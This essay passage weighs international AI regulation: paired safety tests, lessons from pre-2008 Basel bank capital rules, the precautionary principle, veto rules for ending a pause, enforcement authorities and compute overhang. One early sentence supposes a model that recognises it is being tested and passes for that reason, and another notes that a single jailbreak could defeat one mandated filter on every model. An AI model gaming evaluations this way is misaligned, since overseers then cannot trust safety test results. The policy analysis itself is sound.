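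A regulator could also make every model pass the same two tests, designed on different principles. If each test misses the danger 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time. But more tests produce more false alarms. If each test fails a safe model 10% of the time, two tests hold back 19% of safe models, and five hold back 41%. Independence is also hard to achieve, since a model that recognises when it is being tested might pass both tests for that reason.

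### Bank capital before 2008

Banking regulators have already tried a common safety standard on a large scale. The Basel Accords, first agreed in 1988, require banks to hold capital that can absorb losses. Before the financial crisis, the requirement was 8% of a bank's assets, with each asset weighted by its supposed risk. Romano (2019) describes how this worked in practice in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*.

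| A bank's $1,000 asset | Capital it had to hold |
|---|---|
| Business loan | $80 |
| Home mortgage | $40 |
| Investment-grade securities backed by mortgages | $16 |
| US government bond | 0 |

With the $40 of capital that one mortgage required, a bank could instead hold $2,500 of mortgage securities.

The low weight for mortgages was reasonable in the 1980s, when borrowers mostly had good credit. By the mid-2000s, many of the securities contained subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit), yet they still received investment-grade ratings and required only $16. A bank could therefore take on much more risk while complying fully. Banks in many countries held the same assets and used similar risk models, so when house prices fell, they sold at the same time, which pushed prices down further.

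Romano's main evidence is that banks held more of these securities, and in more concentrated amounts, than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds did. *Risk-Based Capital Rules* likewise finds that the first Basel rules and a later American amendment encouraged banks to acquire highly rated mortgage securities.

This comparison doesn't prove that the weights caused the crisis. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the best-known failures, were not commercial banks. Banks also have reasons to copy each other without any rule, because investors rarely blame a manager who fails when everyone else does, and a government is more likely to rescue banks when many fail together. Romano accepts this but argues that the weights gave banks an obvious asset to crowd into. That seems right, and it makes the shared rule one of several causes.

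Better data comes from after the crisis. *Bank Regulatory Reforms and Declining Diversity of Bank Credit Allocation* (Hoshi and Wang, 2021) studied ten large banks that held about 60% of the US banking sector's assets. As capital rules tightened between 2010 and 2015, the average risk weight of the banks' assets fell by about 25%, and more than a third of that fall came from moving money into asset types with lower weights. The banks' portfolios also became steadily more alike. Each bank may have become safer while a simultaneous failure became more likely. But the study had no comparison group of banks outside the rules, so it can't rule out other causes.

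Individual banks have little reason to prevent this, because the benefits of diversity go mostly to the financial system as a whole, as VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out. Romano would let national rules differ somewhat and update the global ones regularly. A Bank of England paper, *Risk sensitivity and risk shifting in banking regulation* (2018), recommends several complementary standards, even if they add complexity. The two shared tests apply the same idea.

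AI regulators could repeat the mistake by making one safeguard the cheapest way to comply. If they approved a particular filter for weapons requests, every developer might install it, and a single jailbreak would then work on every model. Regulators could avoid this by setting the required result and leaving the method open, but inspectors would find compliance harder to check.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

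False alarms also do harm, and if a rule is strict enough, almost all of its alarms are false. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks strong versions of the precautionary principle have an even more basic problem. They reverse the burden of proof, as the Wingspread conference did, and require regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls this "literally paralyzing" because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing.

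For example, a developer can't prove that a new model is harmless, so the principle forbids releasing it. But a government can't prove that banning the model is harmless either, since the ban might delay a medical treatment or help a hostile state. The principle therefore forbids the ban as well.

One reply is to limit the principle to threats of serious or irreversible damage, as the Rio Declaration does. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that strong versions have no such limit. Even the limited principle would clearly cover human extinction, the threat on which Druzin and colleagues base a duty to regulate AI.

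Philosophers have proposed more exact limits. Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if they lack reliable probabilities, the other options could end unacceptably, and they have little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Daniel Steel added a consistency test in 2014, which a version of the principle fails if it forbids the precaution it recommends.

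A ban on superintelligence passes Steel's test only if going without superintelligence doesn't also threaten extinction. Some people think going without it does, because advanced AI might protect humanity from engineered pandemics or other dangers. A rule that counted every conceivable route to extinction would then again forbid both building superintelligence and banning it. Supporters of a ban need a standard of evidence that the danger from superintelligence meets and the danger from its absence does not. I think they can probably find one, but they have to argue for it.

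Gardiner's last condition is harder to meet, because the possible gains from AI are enormous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it immediately increases life expectancy as long as

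(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The calculation deliberately leaves out future generations, who would never be born if humanity went extinct. It also treats risking everyone's life like any other way of gaining years of life. By the same arithmetic, killing 97% of people would be worthwhile if it let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

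It also compares launching now with never launching, although most proposals are for a delay. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved every one of them, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom's more detailed models often favour a pause of months or a few years once the AI exists and researchers can study it directly. The deaths are a much stronger argument against a long delay in which nobody learns anything than against a short, productive pause.

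Delay also has more ordinary drawbacks. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) lists lost products, higher prices and fewer chances to learn by trial and error, though he accepts precaution for some uses, such as pervasive facial recognition by the police. Trial and error is a good way to learn about harms that society can survive.

### Who can end a pause?

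A joint pause needs a rule for ending it. If every member must agree, the most pessimistic one decides, and a safe restart may never happen. Suppose five states each judge whether a restart is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. When a restart is safe, there is about a 41% chance that at least one state will wrongly block it.

| States that must approve a restart | Chance of blocking a safe restart | Chance of allowing a dangerous one |
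|---|---|---|
| All five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Four | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring four of five votes blocks far fewer safe restarts than requiring all five, and the chance of a dangerous restart stays very low. Unanimity makes sense only if a dangerous restart would be vastly worse than a needless delay. Some states would say it is, because extinction is at stake.

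A state can also use its veto for reasons unrelated to safety. A state that is behind in AI might block a safe restart to avoid falling further behind, or demand chips in return for its vote. The Conference on Disarmament, a United Nations forum that works by consensus, has not produced a treaty since the nuclear test ban in 1996. Pakistan has for years blocked talks there on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, because it fears that a ban would lock in India's larger stockpile.

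The need for consensus can also weaken a rule instead of blocking it. When the Basel members tightened their definition of capital after the crisis, they kept three doubtful items that mattered to Japanese, American, and French and German banks. Romano says this protected each country's "national champions". States negotiating an AI standard might ask for exemptions that suit their own developers. Consensus also makes a rule slow to change. Romano suggests this may have discouraged regulators from revising the mortgage weights, although the United States could have set stricter ones for its own banks.

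Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban that nobody chose. To address this risk, the campaign group PauseAI proposes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that states decide the restart conditions in advance. PauseAI's own condition is that developers can build provably safe AI, so the pause would never end if such a proof turned out to be impossible.

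States could instead make the pause expire unless all of them renew it. But then the most optimistic state could end it alone.

### The power to enforce

A worldwide rule also needs an authority strong enough to enforce it. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), tracking chips and large data centres would not be enough if catastrophically dangerous models already existed. Inspectors would also have to monitor how people used those models and supervise even small clusters.

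Whoever controlled such an authority could spy on users or favour one country's companies. Bostrom lists a shift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could backfire. He also warns that an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where democratic oversight is weaker. Thierer thinks global controls could create dangers worse than those they prevent, by limiting liberty and provoking hostility between nations.

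The total risk should include the risk that an authority is abused. Suppose an authority reduces the annual chance of an AI catastrophe from 3% to 1%, but each year there is a 0.5% chance that someone takes control of it and uses it to seize permanent power. The total risk is still about half what it was. But if safety research later cut the developers' unregulated risk to 0.4%, the authority would be more dangerous than the unregulated developers, and its staff and member states might not want to give it up.

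Supporters of a halt see no milder way to prevent the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that parts of its plan might seem extreme, but argues that enforcement must be global because anyone who built superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. The winner of a race to superintelligence might gain far more power than any inspector has.

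An authority that can only stop AI development is also less dangerous than one that builds AI itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites around the world but has no weapons of its own. PauseAI opposes putting all AI development into one organisation because this would create a single point of failure.

Another safeguard is to give the authority little discretion. The AI Futures Project points out that a government could not easily use a uniform limit on computing power to punish a company it disliked. A limit on estimated risk would be easier to abuse, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. The group still considers a risk limit better if a competent and honest government runs it, so there is a trade-off between accuracy and protection from abuse.

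Shared rules can also favor the largest companies. A safety duty that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Regulators could charge fees in proportion to revenue and pay for small developers' tests. Each additional developer can add to the total risk, so regulators might want to keep some barriers, but a company's size is a poor guide to its safety.

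A pause has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders while others catch up. PauseAI considers the worry that some of these newcomers would care less about safety, and replies that they too could not resume work until they could show that their AI was safe.

### Does progress jump when a pause ends?

Chips and training methods can keep improving during a pause on training stronger models. When the pause ends, developers could use this built-up capacity, called an overhang, to suddenly train much larger models. PauseAI quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Nora Belrose that if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.

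New methods would accumulate too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past advances researchers could have made under various limits on computing power and concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of new methods.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies this worry to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would restrict advances in software while their stock of chips kept growing. Forethought estimates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 (5²) times faster than without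 the deal. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year could take a day. A country that cheated could also immediately use all the methods the deal had banned.

Plan A tries to deter cheating by placing each side's data centres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that either government would go through with it, because the country that punished a cheat would probably lose its own data centres in return. Forethought leans towards limiting chips instead and letting software improve slowly. States could add chips later if this went badly, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. But new methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

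There is little historical evidence that a technology jumps ahead after a pause ends. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no examples except a partial and short-lived one in land speed records. A commenter suggested warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the building of battleships, and after the treaty system collapsed, the US Navy grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The post's author replied that the tonnage data were unreliable and that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. Another commenter pointed out that the United States was building ships for a war. Still, countries have so rarely paused an important technology together that the lack of examples is weak evidence about AI.

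There are also economic reasons to expect that developers would not fully catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that impressive AI systems attract more researchers to the field, so a pause would slow some of the work that makes later progress possible. It expects something "in the middle" between developers resuming at their old pace and jumping to where they would have been without the pause.

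Even if progress speeds up after a pause, the risk could still fall. Gan models a 12-month pause at the start of the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario. During the pause, people use only a fairly weak and safe model. Afterwards, developers have more computing power, so they spend less time at each of the more dangerous stages. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, even if safety researchers learn nothing during the pause. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because people then use a more dangerous model during the pause.

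This result assumes that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous however quickly developers take it. If haste makes each step more dangerous, even an early pause could increase the risk. People who worry about an overhang generally believe that haste does make steps more dangerous, so the model doesn't settle the disagreement.

States could also end a pause gradually. If computing power had grown 16-fold during the pause, they could let the permitted size of training runs double every six months, so developers would take two years to use it all. This requires the agreement to still be working when the pause ends. If it collapsed in a crisis, as the naval treaties did, nobody would control the pace. A pause that had also limited chip production would then leave less computing power for a sudden race.
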